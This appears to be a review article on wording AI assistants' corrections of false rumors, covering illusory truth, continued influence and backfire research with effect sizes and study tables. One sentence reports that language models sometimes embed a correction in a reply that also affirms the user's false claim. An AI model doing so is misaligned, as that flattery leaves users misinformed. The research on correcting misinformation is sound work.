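# How AI assistants should word corrections of false rumors

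## What a correction is and why its wording might matter

A correction is any message meant to lower belief in a false claim. Journalists, doctors and public agencies write them, and psychologists have studied since the 1980s why some of them fail. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now write them too, when a user asks about something untrue or takes it for granted. Psychologists have long worried that a denial might strengthen the belief it was meant to end, and the same worry applies to AI assistants. Denying a claim usually requires stating it, and people tend to find a statement truer once they have seen it before.

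Take an invented case. A town has drained its reservoir, and a rumor goes round that it did so because someone poisoned the water. (A rumor is a claim in circulation that nobody has established. A false rumor is one the evidence shows to be untrue.) In fact the town drained the reservoir to replace a valve, and the water passed its tests. A resident asks an assistant whether the poisoning story is true. The assistant might answer:

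> The town drained the reservoir so workers could replace a valve. The water was not poisoned, and it passed its tests.

Or it might answer:

> The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve. The water passed its tests.

Both replies are accurate. The first puts "reservoir" beside "poison" twice, so a month later the resident might remember the pairing and forget the "not". The second avoids that but never answers the question, so the resident has to work out alone that the valve rules out the poison.

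### The parts of a correction and the ways it can fail

A correction can have up to four parts: the claim (someone poisoned the water), a verdict on it (false), the reason for the verdict (the water passed its tests) and the true account (the town was replacing a valve). A retraction gives only the claim and the verdict, as in "it is not true that arson caused the fire", an example from *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022). A refutation also explains why the claim is false or what happened instead. The assistant's first reply is a refutation, and its second is a fact-only correction, which gives the true account without stating the false claim.

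The worry about the first reply rests on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement truer after seeing or hearing it before. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) describe the usual experiment in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Participants read a set of trivia statements and later judge the truth of another set, about half of it repeated from the first and half new. They rate the repeated statements as truer. Knowing the correct answer gives little protection. Ecker and colleagues' review gives the example of "Deer meat is called veal", which seems truer the second time even to people who know that the word is venison. The usual explanation is that people treat a sentence's familiarity, and how easily they take it in, as signs that it is true.

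A different problem is the continued influence effect, in which a corrected claim still shapes what people infer or decide, even when they accept the correction. In *The Debunking Handbook*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2011) describe a classic experiment in which people read about a warehouse fire and some paint and gas cans on the premises. Later in the story they learned that there had been no cans. They remembered and accepted this, but when asked why there had been so much smoke, they still mentioned the oil paint. They did so less often when the story supplied another cause, lighter fluid and accelerant. Cook and Lewandowsky's explanation is that a bare retraction leaves a gap in the reader's understanding of events, and people prefer a wrong explanation to none. People also look for an explanation when a reservoir is empty, which is a reason to expect that telling them about the valve will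 help more than calling the rumor "false".

Continued influence means that a correction worked less well than hoped. In a backfire, the correction makes the person believe the false claim more. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, separate two supposed mechanisms. In a familiarity backfire, the correction leaves belief higher than no correction would have, because it made the claim more familiar. Their example is the sentence "eating apricot seeds does NOT cure cancer", which links apricot seeds to curing cancer again. In a worldview backfire, the correction raises belief because it threatens something the person is committed to. A resident who has long thought that the council lies about the water might take a denial as proof of a cover-up. Leaving the rumor unstated could help only with a familiarity backfire, because the suspicious resident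 would also object to a correction that gave only the true explanation.

People often confuse the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim without a correction raises belief in it, with familiarity backfire, in which repeating the claim inside a correction does the same. Swire-Thompson and colleagues distinguish the two. The illusory truth effect is robust, but they found "little to no empirical support" for familiarity backfire.

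### Baselines and effect sizes

Whether a correction raised belief depends on what it is compared with. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) used four groups of participants, and the same design would work for the reservoir rumor. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 0 (certain there is no poison) to 10 (certain there is poison).

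| What the group read | Average belief in the poisoning |
|---|---|
| Nothing about poison | 2.0 |
| The rumor | 5.0 |
| The rumor, then the correction | 2.8 |
| The correction only | 2.4 |

Compared with the group that read only the rumor (the no-correction baseline), the correction lowered belief from 5.0 to 2.8. Corrected readers' belief was still 0.8 higher than that of the group that read nothing (the never-heard-it baseline), which is continued influence. The people in the last row learned of the rumor only through the correction. In this made-up town, it raised their belief by 0.4, which would be a familiarity backfire. The real experiments, with 1,718 participants in all and a week between reading and testing, gave substantial evidence against such a backfire overall.

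The right baseline depends on the user. A resident who asks about the poison has already heard the rumor, so a correction should be compared with hearing the rumor and getting no correction. A resident who only asks why the reservoir is empty may never have heard the rumor, in which case a denial would introduce them to it.

A study can show that a correction backfired only if it has a baseline, either the same people's answers before the correction or a comparison group that got no correction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a 2023 attempt to reproduce a reported backfire, used both. It questioned participants before the correction, straight after it and a week later, and compared them with a group that got no correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues set aside a much-cited 2005 experiment because it had neither baseline. Its participants misremembered false items as true more often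 than true items as false, which may well be due to familiarity, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have been better off without the corrections.

Studies use different rating scales, some with 5 points and others with 11, so researchers usually report an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups or conditions measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average, and g is d adjusted for small samples. Suppose the standard deviation in the reservoir table is 2 points. The benefit to people who had heard the rumor is then (5.0 − 2.8) / 2, or d = 1.1, and the harm to newcomers is (2.4 − 2.0) / 2, or d = 0.2. At d = 0.5, if answers follow the usual bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 percent of the lower group.

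Henderson and colleagues quote a 2010 estimate for the illusory truth effect of d = 0.39 when researchers track the same statements over time and d = 0.50 when they compare repeated statements with new ones. These figures are a little less precise than they look, because 23 of the 51 studies behind the estimate reported no standard deviations, and the analysts had to fill them in from the other studies.

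### How the advice changed

Cook and Lewandowsky first published their handbook in November 2011 as a short, free guide for people dealing with misinformation. They treated familiarity backfire as a fact and advised, "Ideally, avoid mentioning the myth altogether while correcting it." Their evidence was a study of a flyer that debunked myths about the flu vaccine. People could tell the myths from the facts right after reading it, but some did worse half an hour later. If a writer had to mention the myth, Cook and Lewandowsky recommended putting the core fact in the headline and a warning before the myth. Their sample text, about the sun and global warming, gave the fact, then the myth, then an explanation.

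The flyer study was too weak to rely on so heavily. It was still unpublished, and another team had failed to replicate it, when Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020. They also pointed out that corrections about vaccines had produced worldview backfires in other experiments, so even if the flyer did harm, familiarity may not have been the reason.

By 2017 Lewandowsky had worked on two studies that looked for a familiarity backfire where theory predicted one and did not find it. His advice hardly moved. In *Claiming that Listerine alleviates cold symptoms is false* (2017) he still told communicators to leave the myth out as a precaution, and offered as a model "Listerine freshens your breath and nothing else." (The makers of the mouthwash had claimed for decades that it helped with colds. They then spent 10 million dollars over 16 months on advertisements taking the claim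 back, after which more than half of consumers still gave the supposed medicinal effect as a key reason for buying it.)

On the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky explained why he expected that a backfire might still appear among people who were only half attending, such as drivers with the radio on. Many memory researchers suppose that a correction attaches a "negation tag" to the claim in memory. A familiar claim comes to mind without effort, but remembering the tag takes deliberate recall, which fades faster than familiarity. In one of the two studies, belief in corrected myths rose again after a week while belief in confirmed facts held steady, which fits this account. Lewandowsky's guess was reasonable, but belief in the myths never rose above its starting level, even in older people and after three weeks, so the study is evidence only that corrections wear off.

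George Lakoff, a linguist at Berkeley, gave similar advice, but his concern was who sets the terms of an argument. He was thinking about journalists who quoted President Trump's claims to rebut them. "Denying a frame activates the frame," he told Brian Stelter in an interview that CNN (2018) published; when Nixon said "I am not a crook", everyone thought of a crook. Lakoff advised starting with the truth, briefly saying what the lie is, and then returning to the truth. Stelter called this a truth sandwich, and the name stuck. In the version that Poynter (2020) reprinted from Twitter, Lakoff also advised avoiding the lie's specific language if possible and repeating truths more often than lies. In 2020, Swire-Thompson and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the sandwich works better than other orders.

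That same year, the handbook's two writers and 20 other researchers rewrote it and dropped most of the warning. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) tells readers not to hold back from correcting for fear of a backfire. It now recommends stating the myth once, directly before the rebuttal, in the order fact, myth, fallacy, fact, where "fallacy" means an explanation of how the myth misleads. It still advises against repeating a myth needlessly or drawing attention to one that hardly anyone knows. If nobody has heard that earwax can dissolve concrete, there is no point in denying it in public. The handbook also keeps some of Lakoff's concern that whoever answers a claim is to some extent talking on the claimant's terms.

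### When the speaker is an assistant

Most of this advice is for people who address a crowd and have to guess what it has heard. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, for instance, worry about the BBC publicizing a correction of something its audience never believed. An assistant often does not have to guess, because the user has just typed the rumor. Denying it then exposes the user once more to a claim they already know, and a reply that avoids mentioning the claim may look evasive. But users may also state a rumor in passing while asking for help with something else. The correction can then end up inside a reply that also affirms the user, according to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models answer people who assert false things.

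The reply is also private. On social media a correction can change the minds of bystanders as well as the person it addresses, as Ecker and colleagues note in their review, but it can also embarrass that person in front of them. A chat reply has no bystanders, so it does neither, and nobody else is there to add what it left out. The reply may also be long. Lewandowsky and colleagues ask that the correction be virtually impossible to overlook, even for someone skimming, and a denial in the fourth paragraph of a long answer about reservoir maintenance would not meet that standard.

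The wording of an assistant's corrections may also matter because it reaches so many people. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. Unlike a newspaper editor's phrasing habits, which affect one newspaper, a model's appear in every conversation where a false claim comes up. At that scale, even a backfire of d = 0.05 would be worth knowing about, but an ordinary experiment would miss it. A researcher comparing two groups needs roughly 6,300 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. The groups in the first of Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's experiments had between 81 and 108 people.

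## How much repetition adds to belief and how much a correction takes away

When a denial states the rumor, the repetition increases belief and the word "false" reduces it, so the safety of the denial depends on which effect is larger. Psychologists have measured the effect of repetition since the 1970s, but few have measured it and the effect of a correction in the same experiment and on the same scale.

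### Why a repeated statement seems truer

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the original 1977 experiment. Participants judged a list of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In two later sessions, half the statements were repeated and half were new. Truth ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, by as much for the false ones as for the true ones.

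In most later experiments, participants first read statements while doing a task usually unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is (the exposure stage). Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of old and new statements (the test stage). The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new. Hassan and Barber's first experiment used a one-week delay and a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.76 and old ones 4.49.

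Hassan and Barber wanted to know what many repetitions do, and in a second experiment they showed some statements 27 times. Belief kept rising, but along a logarithmic curve. Roughly, the rating is a + b × ln(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier showings. Going from no earlier showing to one adds 0.69b, while going from five to six adds only 0.15b. If rumors behave like trivia, a resident who has heard the poisoning story all over town gains little extra familiarity from a denial. A resident who first learns of the story from the denial takes the largest step on the curve. (Hassan and Barber used only true statements, and nobody had denied them, so the curve describes the familiarity and not the denial.)

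The usual explanation for why repetition adds to belief is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a sentence. People treat that ease as a sign of truth, which is often sensible because the two tend to go together in everyday life. Ease can have this effect without repetition, and Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read. According to referential theory, a related idea, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a sentence mentions, here the reservoir and the poison, and these links make the sentence easier to process. Many researchers think this ease produces familiarity, the sense of having met a claim before.

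Another explanation is that people forget where a claim came from. In *Reading is believing*, Henkel and Mattson (2011) had undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. The students judged statements they had read several times to be more valid regardless of source, even when they barely remembered the source. A resident who remembers the poison but forgets the "not" would be making a similar mistake.

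These explanations differ on how well a denial can work if it repeats the rumor. According to Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, repetition increases fluency automatically, but people don't interpret that fluency automatically. In one of their experiments, participants changed how they interpreted the feeling of ease depending on how well it tracked the truth. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* gives a more optimistic account, which treats the effect as rational. If a source usually tells the truth but sometimes slips, hearing it say the same thing again is some evidence that the first time was not a slip. On that view, repeating a claim in a denial should not make people believe it more, since the speaker is asserting the opposite.

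If the source-forgetting account is right, people with the worst memory for a label should be the most misled. Koger (2026) tested this with 102 participants in a master's thesis, *Clarifying the Illusory Truth Effect*. Participants saw trivia statements three times each, some of them labeled "true" or "false", and judged them a week later. Those with weaker memory for the source did not show a larger effect, though with so few participants this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Repetition also made the statements labeled "false" seem less true, whereas the fluency account on its own would predict the opposite.

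### The size of the effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of how much repetition adds to belief. It combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of g = 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow the usual bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated as more true than about 64 percent of new ones. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 199 moderators rated 45.3 percent of new headlines as true and 48.5 percent of repeated ones.

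Before an adjustment for small-study effects, Ye and colleagues' estimate was 0.57. Small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, partly because a small study with a null result often stays in a drawer. The adjustment fits a line through the studies,

g = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error)²,

and takes β₀, the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, as the answer. One of the journal's reviewers had asked for it, as the *Peer Review File* shows. It is a rough tool when studies differ as much as these do, and Ye and colleagues ask readers to treat the corrected figure with caution. They also had to fill in many missing standard deviations and correlations from other studies. Lower or higher guesses for those move the estimate between 0.35 and 0.44, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its existence is not.

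Some differences between studies matter for rumors. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary declarative statements, mostly trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines, which are probably closer to what people bring to an assistant. When participants judged the truth of each statement on first reading it, the effect was 0.10 and not clearly above zero, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. A resident who mentions the poisoning story in passing may therefore be more exposed to the effect than one who asks whether it is true, who is already judging it. The protection from judging a statement early may not last, though. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it disappeared after about two days.

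The effect of repetition was 0.46 with no delay between exposure and test, 0.36 after two days to a week and 0.25 after more than a week, but Ye and colleagues found no reliable decline once they allowed for other differences between the studies. This persistence is a reason to worry about denials, since people may forget a denial before the effect of repetition fades.

### What happens when people learn that a statement is false

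In some of the studies, participants got a sign during or soon after the exposure stage that a statement was false. Across all such signs, the illusory truth effect reversed (g = −0.18), so participants later rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. Ye and colleagues split this result by type of sign in the *Supplementary Information* to the meta-analysis.

| Sign that the statement is false | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
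|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Label, such as "false" | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
| Qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| Source known to be unreliable | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Feedback right after each judgment | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
| Feedback after the exposure stage | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |

It is tempting to read the table as a ranking, with labels at the bottom and delayed feedback at the top. The numbers of effect sizes argue against this. Immediate feedback rests on two, and the interval for labels runs from just below zero to above the figure for no sign at all. Five results cannot show whether labels abolish the illusory truth effect or leave it untouched. (The main article prints a different set of numbers for the same categories, from 0.04 for labels to −1.12 for delayed feedback, also under the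 letter g. Those are differences from the no-sign condition after adjustment for other features of the studies.)

The figure for delayed feedback is the most interesting one for an assistant because, as in an ordinary correction, the person meets the claim and later learns that it is false. But in some of these studies, participants got the feedback at the start of the test stage, just before they rated the statements. Part of the −0.90 may therefore come from the feedback being fresh in their memory.

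A doubtful source, such as an advertiser, is a reason for caution, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a statement is false. In a 2025 experiment, *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, labeling statements as advertising or as scientific studies made no significant difference to how true people later found them.

### Weighing the two forces in one experiment

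Ye and colleagues compare repeated statements with new ones, but they do not measure how much a correction lowers belief in a claim people have already heard, which companies and assistants need to know. In *Familiarity backfire effects?*, Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both repetition and correction in five studies with 4,337 participants. They used false stories about companies, such as the rumor that workers at the Corona brewery urinate into the beer. Managers evidently worry about denying such stories. In a pilot survey of 301 managers, 69 percent had heard that a correction might backfire.

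In Study 1, 466 Americans first saw 12 damaging stories about well-known brands, half of them false, with no labels. After an unrelated task, which included looking for patterns in Jackson Pollock paintings, they saw the same 12 stories mixed with 12 new ones and rated the accuracy of each from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). At this point one group saw the false stories without a label. Another saw them with the label "Disputed by 3rd party fact-checkers", and a third with "False based on 3rd party fact-checkers". Average belief in the false stories came out as follows:

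- new, no label: 2.24
- repeated, no label: 2.40
- repeated, "disputed": 2.22
- repeated, "false": 1.81

The repetition effect is the difference that a previous showing makes when nobody corrects the story: 2.40 − 2.24 = +0.16. (Nibat and colleagues give 0.15, because they subtracted before rounding.) The correction effect is the difference a label makes to a repeated story. For "false" it is 1.81 − 2.40 = −0.59, and for "disputed" it is 2.22 − 2.40 = −0.18. Adding the two effects gives the net effect:

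- "false": 0.16 − 0.59 = −0.43
- "disputed": 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02

Repetition raised belief by 0.28 standard deviations (d). The "false" label lowered it by 1.10, almost four times as much, while the "disputed" label lowered it by 0.33, which only roughly cancelled the effect of repetition.

The 2.40 cancels out, so the net effect is belief in a repeated, labeled story minus belief in a new, unlabeled one. Nibat and colleagues would have called a net effect above zero a backfire. This test is harder for a correction to pass than the usual comparison with a no-correction baseline. For example, a label that lowered belief by 0.10 would have failed it despite passing the usual test.

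The harder test is the right one here because an assistant deciding whether to state a rumor is also deciding whether the reader encounters it one more time. In Study 1, the uncorrected group saw the stories exactly as often as the corrected groups did, so comparing them makes the denial look better than it should. The net effect makes up for this by counting the whole repetition effect against the correction.

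### When the label is no longer there

In Study 1, the label was on the screen while people gave their ratings, so they may have just been repeating the label's verdict. Study 2 had the same weakness because it repeated the design, this time with 987 people. Half of its stories were about invented brands, in case people are easier to mislead about companies they know nothing about. Nibat and colleagues removed the label from the test stage in Studies 3 and 4.

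In Study 3, participants saw the stories three times, with a "false" label only the second time. In Study 4, 1,400 people saw the label only the first time they saw a story, then saw the story again without it. They were in the same position as the resident who learns about the poisoning rumor from an assistant's denial and then hears it from a neighbor.

| Study | Label visible | New, no label | Repeated, no label | Repeated, "disputed" | Repeated, "false" | Net, "disputed" | Net, "false" |
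|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | During rating | 2.24 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 1.81 | −0.02 | −0.43 |
| 2, known brands | During rating | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.09 | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| 2, invented brands | During rating | 2.28 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.07 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| 3 | Second showing only | 2.14 | 2.33 | not used | 1.85 | not used | −0.29 |
| 4 | First showing only | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.05 | 1.77 | −0.05 | −0.33 |

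The net effect of "false" is below zero in every row, and none of the net effects of "disputed" differs reliably from zero. Study 4 is the most useful for judging how labels affect people new to a story, because its net effect compares people who learned of a story when it was shown with a label to people who had never seen it. Those who learned of it with a label believed it 0.33 points less than those who had never seen it, while those who saw it without a label believed it 0.21 points more.

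A later study repeated this design with 994 people and a gap of three days before the test. Both labels left people believing the repeated stories less than new ones. The result for "disputed" is a little odd, because that label had only cancelled the effect of repetition in the same-day test, and labels should weaken as memory fades. Chance variation between the two samples is the most likely explanation. Three days is also a short time for a rumor, but Koger's results after a week were in the same direction for "false". However, Koger's participants rated the statements for truth when they first saw them, and the meta-analysis suggests that this alone shrinks the illusory truth effect.

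All these labels were bare retractions, so a fuller correction should reduce belief more. But the labels were backed by outside fact-checkers, and an assistant speaking for itself may have less authority.

### Why labels look weak in the meta-analysis

Ye and colleagues made a different comparison, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their average for labels, 0.27, and these results.

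Ye and colleagues excluded every study in which the sign of falsehood was present during the test, which rules out Studies 1 and 2. They also excluded studies that showed a statement more than once before the test, as Study 3 did. Only Study 4 has roughly the design they pooled, but Nibat and colleagues published it after the search for studies had ended.

The meta-analysis also tests whether people who saw labels rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. A label can lower belief a great deal without changing that gap. In Study 1, the "false" label lowered belief in repeated stories by 0.59, to an average of 1.81, while new stories with the same label averaged 1.70. Someone looking only at the 0.11 gap would conclude that the label had failed to stop the illusory truth effect. The same caution applies to a well-known result. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*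 (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) found that repetition makes fake headlines more believable even when a label says that fact-checkers contest them, but the label could still lower belief in all of the headlines.

Study 4 allows a fair comparison. Among people who had seen "false" labels at first exposure, the repeated stories averaged 1.77 and new, unlabeled false stories averaged 2.02, a gap of −0.25. Nibat and colleagues' effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.57, so the gap is roughly −0.44 standard deviations, below Ye and colleagues' entire interval for labels. Among people who had seen "disputed" labels, the averages were 2.05 and 2.03, a gap of about +0.04 standard deviations, just inside the interval.

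The wording of the label probably explains some of the remaining effect. Ye and colleagues give "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" as their example of a label in the article, but their supplement describes labels as explicit "true" and "false" tags, so the category may well contain both. They also note that "disputed" labels had done little in earlier work, and that explicit "false" labels had eliminated the effect in a brain-imaging study, *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* (Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter, 2005). With only five effect sizes, one or two weakly worded labels could raise the average a lot.

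Nibat and colleagues' Studies 3 and 4 deserve more weight than the meta-analytic average on whether a plain "false" label lowers belief in a claim more than repeating the claim raises it. Both studies were large and preregistered, and participants had to remember the label. But a single team ran them, using one kind of material and American online workers who saw 24 different stories in one sitting.

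### Belief recovers more than attitudes do

Nibat and colleagues also asked participants how they felt about each accused brand, from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). In Study 2, a separate group of 169 people who saw no stories gave the well-known brands an average of 5.45. People who had seen a false story twice gave them 3.87, and those who saw it with a "false" label the second time gave them 3.88, so the label recovered almost none of the loss. The invented brands averaged 4.63 with no story, 3.33 after the repeated story and 3.60 when the repeat was labeled. For these brands, the label recovered 0.27 of the 1.30 points lost, or about a fifth.

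Some of that loss may come from how the researchers asked for ratings. The no-story group saw only a brand name, while everyone else rated the brand directly under an accusation against it, and people are likely to rate a beer lower just after reading about urine. In Studies 3 and 4, where the label was not shown at the end, labeling the story "false" improved ratings by about 0.2 points. After three days, the improvement was too small to count as a net gain.

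Repetition raised belief in every study but had no significant effect on brand ratings in any of them. A 2022 study of vaccine headlines, *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, found a similar pattern. People rated repeated anti-vaccine headlines as more accurate than headlines they had seen once (2.56 against 2.18), but their intentions to get vaccinated did not change. People's feelings and intentions evidently depend on much more than whether they accept one claim. Nibat and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people who did not believe a rumor that McDonald's used worm meat still felt less like eating there. Similarly, a resident might accept that nobody poisoned the reservoir and keep buying bottled water.

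## Deciding whether to state the rumor at all

In Nibat and colleagues' experiments, the word "false" reduced belief in a rumor more than repeating the rumor once more increased it. If this holds generally, an assistant should rarely need to leave a rumor unstated. Earlier advice was to avoid stating rumors, based partly on experiments with older adults whose memory of the denial had begun to fade, the people a denial seems most likely to mislead.

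### The case for silence

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) reported the best known of these experiments in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*. They showed 32 younger adults and 32 older ones (aged 71 to 86) health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Half of the claims appeared once and half appeared three times, always with the label. After half an hour or three days, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and answered "true", "false" or "new". The table gives the share of claims labeled "false" that participants called "true".

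| Group and delay | After one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, half an hour | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, three days | 24% | 14% |

After half an hour, warning older adults three times that a claim was false worked better than warning them once, so they must have taken in the warnings. After three days, three warnings worked less well than one. Skurnik and colleagues concluded that the older adults had forgotten the warnings but still found the claim familiar.

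The result is alarming, but it can't support the advice to say nothing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues set this 2005 experiment aside because it had no baseline. It compared three warnings with one, while an assistant is usually choosing between one and none. The experiment was also small, with only about 16 older adults taking the three-day test. Each had seen nine "false" claims once and nine three times, so the rise from 28 to 40 percent comes to about one claim per person. A later study of continued influence, which Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick cite, found that several retractions worked better than one.

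Participants were also recalling labels, which is not quite the same as believing claims. For ethical reasons, Skurnik and colleagues used only true health claims, so someone who forgot the "false" label on the aspirin claim and took it to be true was correct.

In a second experiment, some participants saw claims twice with question marks and learned whether they were true only at the third showing. This is closer to real life, where a rumor usually circulates for a while before anyone denies it. Twenty minutes later, the older adults in this group said that 35 percent of the claims labeled false at the third showing were true, compared with 24 percent of those labeled false at their only showing. Both kinds of claim were denied once, so the difference came from the two earlier showings without a label, though Skurnik and colleagues describe it as a denial backfiring.

 

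The other main piece of evidence was a study of a flu-vaccine flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It compared people who had read the flyer with people who had not, and the readers had more negative attitudes to the vaccine, according to Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's summary. But Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz never published the study. In 2013 Cameron and colleagues tested the flyer again, measuring what people knew about the vaccine beforehand and a week later. Every version reduced misconceptions. The "myths vs. facts" format did best, and a version with only the facts did worst.

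Schwarz and colleagues (2007), in *Setting People Straight*, concluded that in most cases "it will be safer to refrain from any reiteration of the myths". They also worried that a denial could lend its source's authority to the rumor. In 2000 a story about flesh-eating bananas spread on the internet, and people came to attribute it to the CDC and the *Los Angeles Times*, both of which had tried to debunk it. Similarly, a resident who reads an assistant's denial that the local reservoir was poisoned might remember, months later, only that the assistant had said something about poison in the reservoir.

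Schwarz and colleagues cite as evidence a 2004 experiment by Fragale and Heath. Participants saw statements two or five times, such as one that the wax in Cup-o-Noodles cups causes cancer in rats. The more often they had seen a statement, the more likely they were to attribute it to *Consumer Reports* rather than the *National Enquirer*. The experiment is good evidence that repetition makes a claim seem well sourced, but as Schwarz and colleagues describe it, it involved no denials.

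Schwarz and colleagues accepted that stating a myth could work if the correction tied it so closely to the fact that encountering the myth again would bring the fact to mind, though they thought this was hard to do. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) still thought it more promising to make the truth easy to take in than to repeat the falsehood.

The evidence for worldview backfire has also weakened. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives believed more strongly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and failed to reproduce the effect. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson et al., 2022) reported a consensus that backfires occur only in limited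 circumstances, and linked apparent backfires to unreliable measurement. A user's politics are therefore a poor reason for an assistant to withhold a correction.

### People who have never heard the rumor

Denials seem riskiest when the reader hasn't already heard the rumor. The first encounter with a claim adds the most familiarity, and a denial also suggests that somebody believes the claim, since otherwise there would be no reason to deny it.

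Autry and Duarte (2021) found the backfire effect that this reasoning predicts. As Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants read a story of several paragraphs, which in some versions contained a false detail ("he saw a blue car"). Later the story denied the detail ("the car was not blue"), replaced it ("the car was red") or did neither. People who read only the denial relied on the false detail more than people who read neither the detail nor the denial. However, this experiment used a single story, and the difference was not significant in a second experiment with more varied stories.

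Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested the same possibility in three experiments, using claims they chose for their obscurity. Each denial showed only the claim, the word "FALSE" and a red cross, because an explanation would have made the denial easier to remember. A week later, participants rated statements that did not repeat a claim but would follow if it were true, such as "Facebook is investing money into promoting inoffensive language on its platform." They then rated the claims themselves. Both scales ran from 0 to 10, and higher numbers mean more influence from the false claims.

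| Experiment | Inference: saw nothing | Inference: saw only the denial | Belief: saw nothing | Belief: saw only the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| 3, easy side task | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
| 3, hard side task | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

In Experiment 1, denials backfired on the inference questions by about a third of a standard deviation, but not on direct belief. Experiment 2 repeated the test with larger groups, and the backfire disappeared. In Experiment 3, participants had to hold a pattern of dots in mind while reading each denial. The hard version of this task was meant to weaken their memory of the word "FALSE" but leave the rumor's familiarity intact. The denial still did not raise belief, and with the easy version it lowered belief. Across the three experiments, the inference scores were about nine times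 more probable if the denial had no effect than if it had one.

In Experiment 2, people who answered the inference questions right after reading the denials averaged 3.65, well below the 5.01 of people who had seen nothing. After a week this benefit had gone, which is a disappointing result for a denial. Denying a rumor to people who haven't heard it seems to leave them roughly where they started, at least when the denial gives no reasons.

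Prike and colleagues used news reports, which are closer to what an assistant discusses. In one report, a football club left its star player out of an important match. In some versions, the team chairman said the reason was not a failed drug test, although nobody had mentioned drugs. In Experiment 1, 276 people answered open questions about the reports. Those who had read only a denial did not mention the false cause significantly more often than those who had read neither the claim nor a denial.

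Experiment 2 had 604 participants and used rating scales. A denial on its own lowered reliance on the false cause immediately (d = 0.48) but made no difference a week later (d = 0.04). These results closely match those of Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's second experiment, though the materials were quite different.

Experiment 3 tested denials that people had reason to doubt. In one, a city spokesperson said the cost of a new stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. Such denials had no significant effect on rating scales, but they increased mentions of the false cause in open answers. One participant reasoned that since the city denied it, "it is probably due to the sports arena." More credible denials, about a house fire and a car crash, lowered reliance on the false cause as measured by the rating scales (d = 0.47) and did not raise it in the open answers.

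### Why the results differ

Chance may explain much of the evidence for backfire effects. Autry and Duarte found a backfire with one story, but it weakened when they used more stories, and Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick did not find theirs again on a second attempt. The open-ended questions in Prike and colleagues' third experiment have a different weakness. People who have never heard of a false cause almost never mention it, so their score starts near zero and can only rise. Telling them about the false cause, even in a good denial, can raise the score and look like a backfire.

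Autry and Duarte explained their finding in terms of what linguists call licensing. A denial is licensed if the listener already knows the claim or could easily have thought of it. "The butler didn't do it" is licensed in a murder mystery, but "the table was not square" is unlicensed if nobody has mentioned a table. They argued that readers work harder to process an unlicensed denial, and that this extra work makes the denied claim more familiar.

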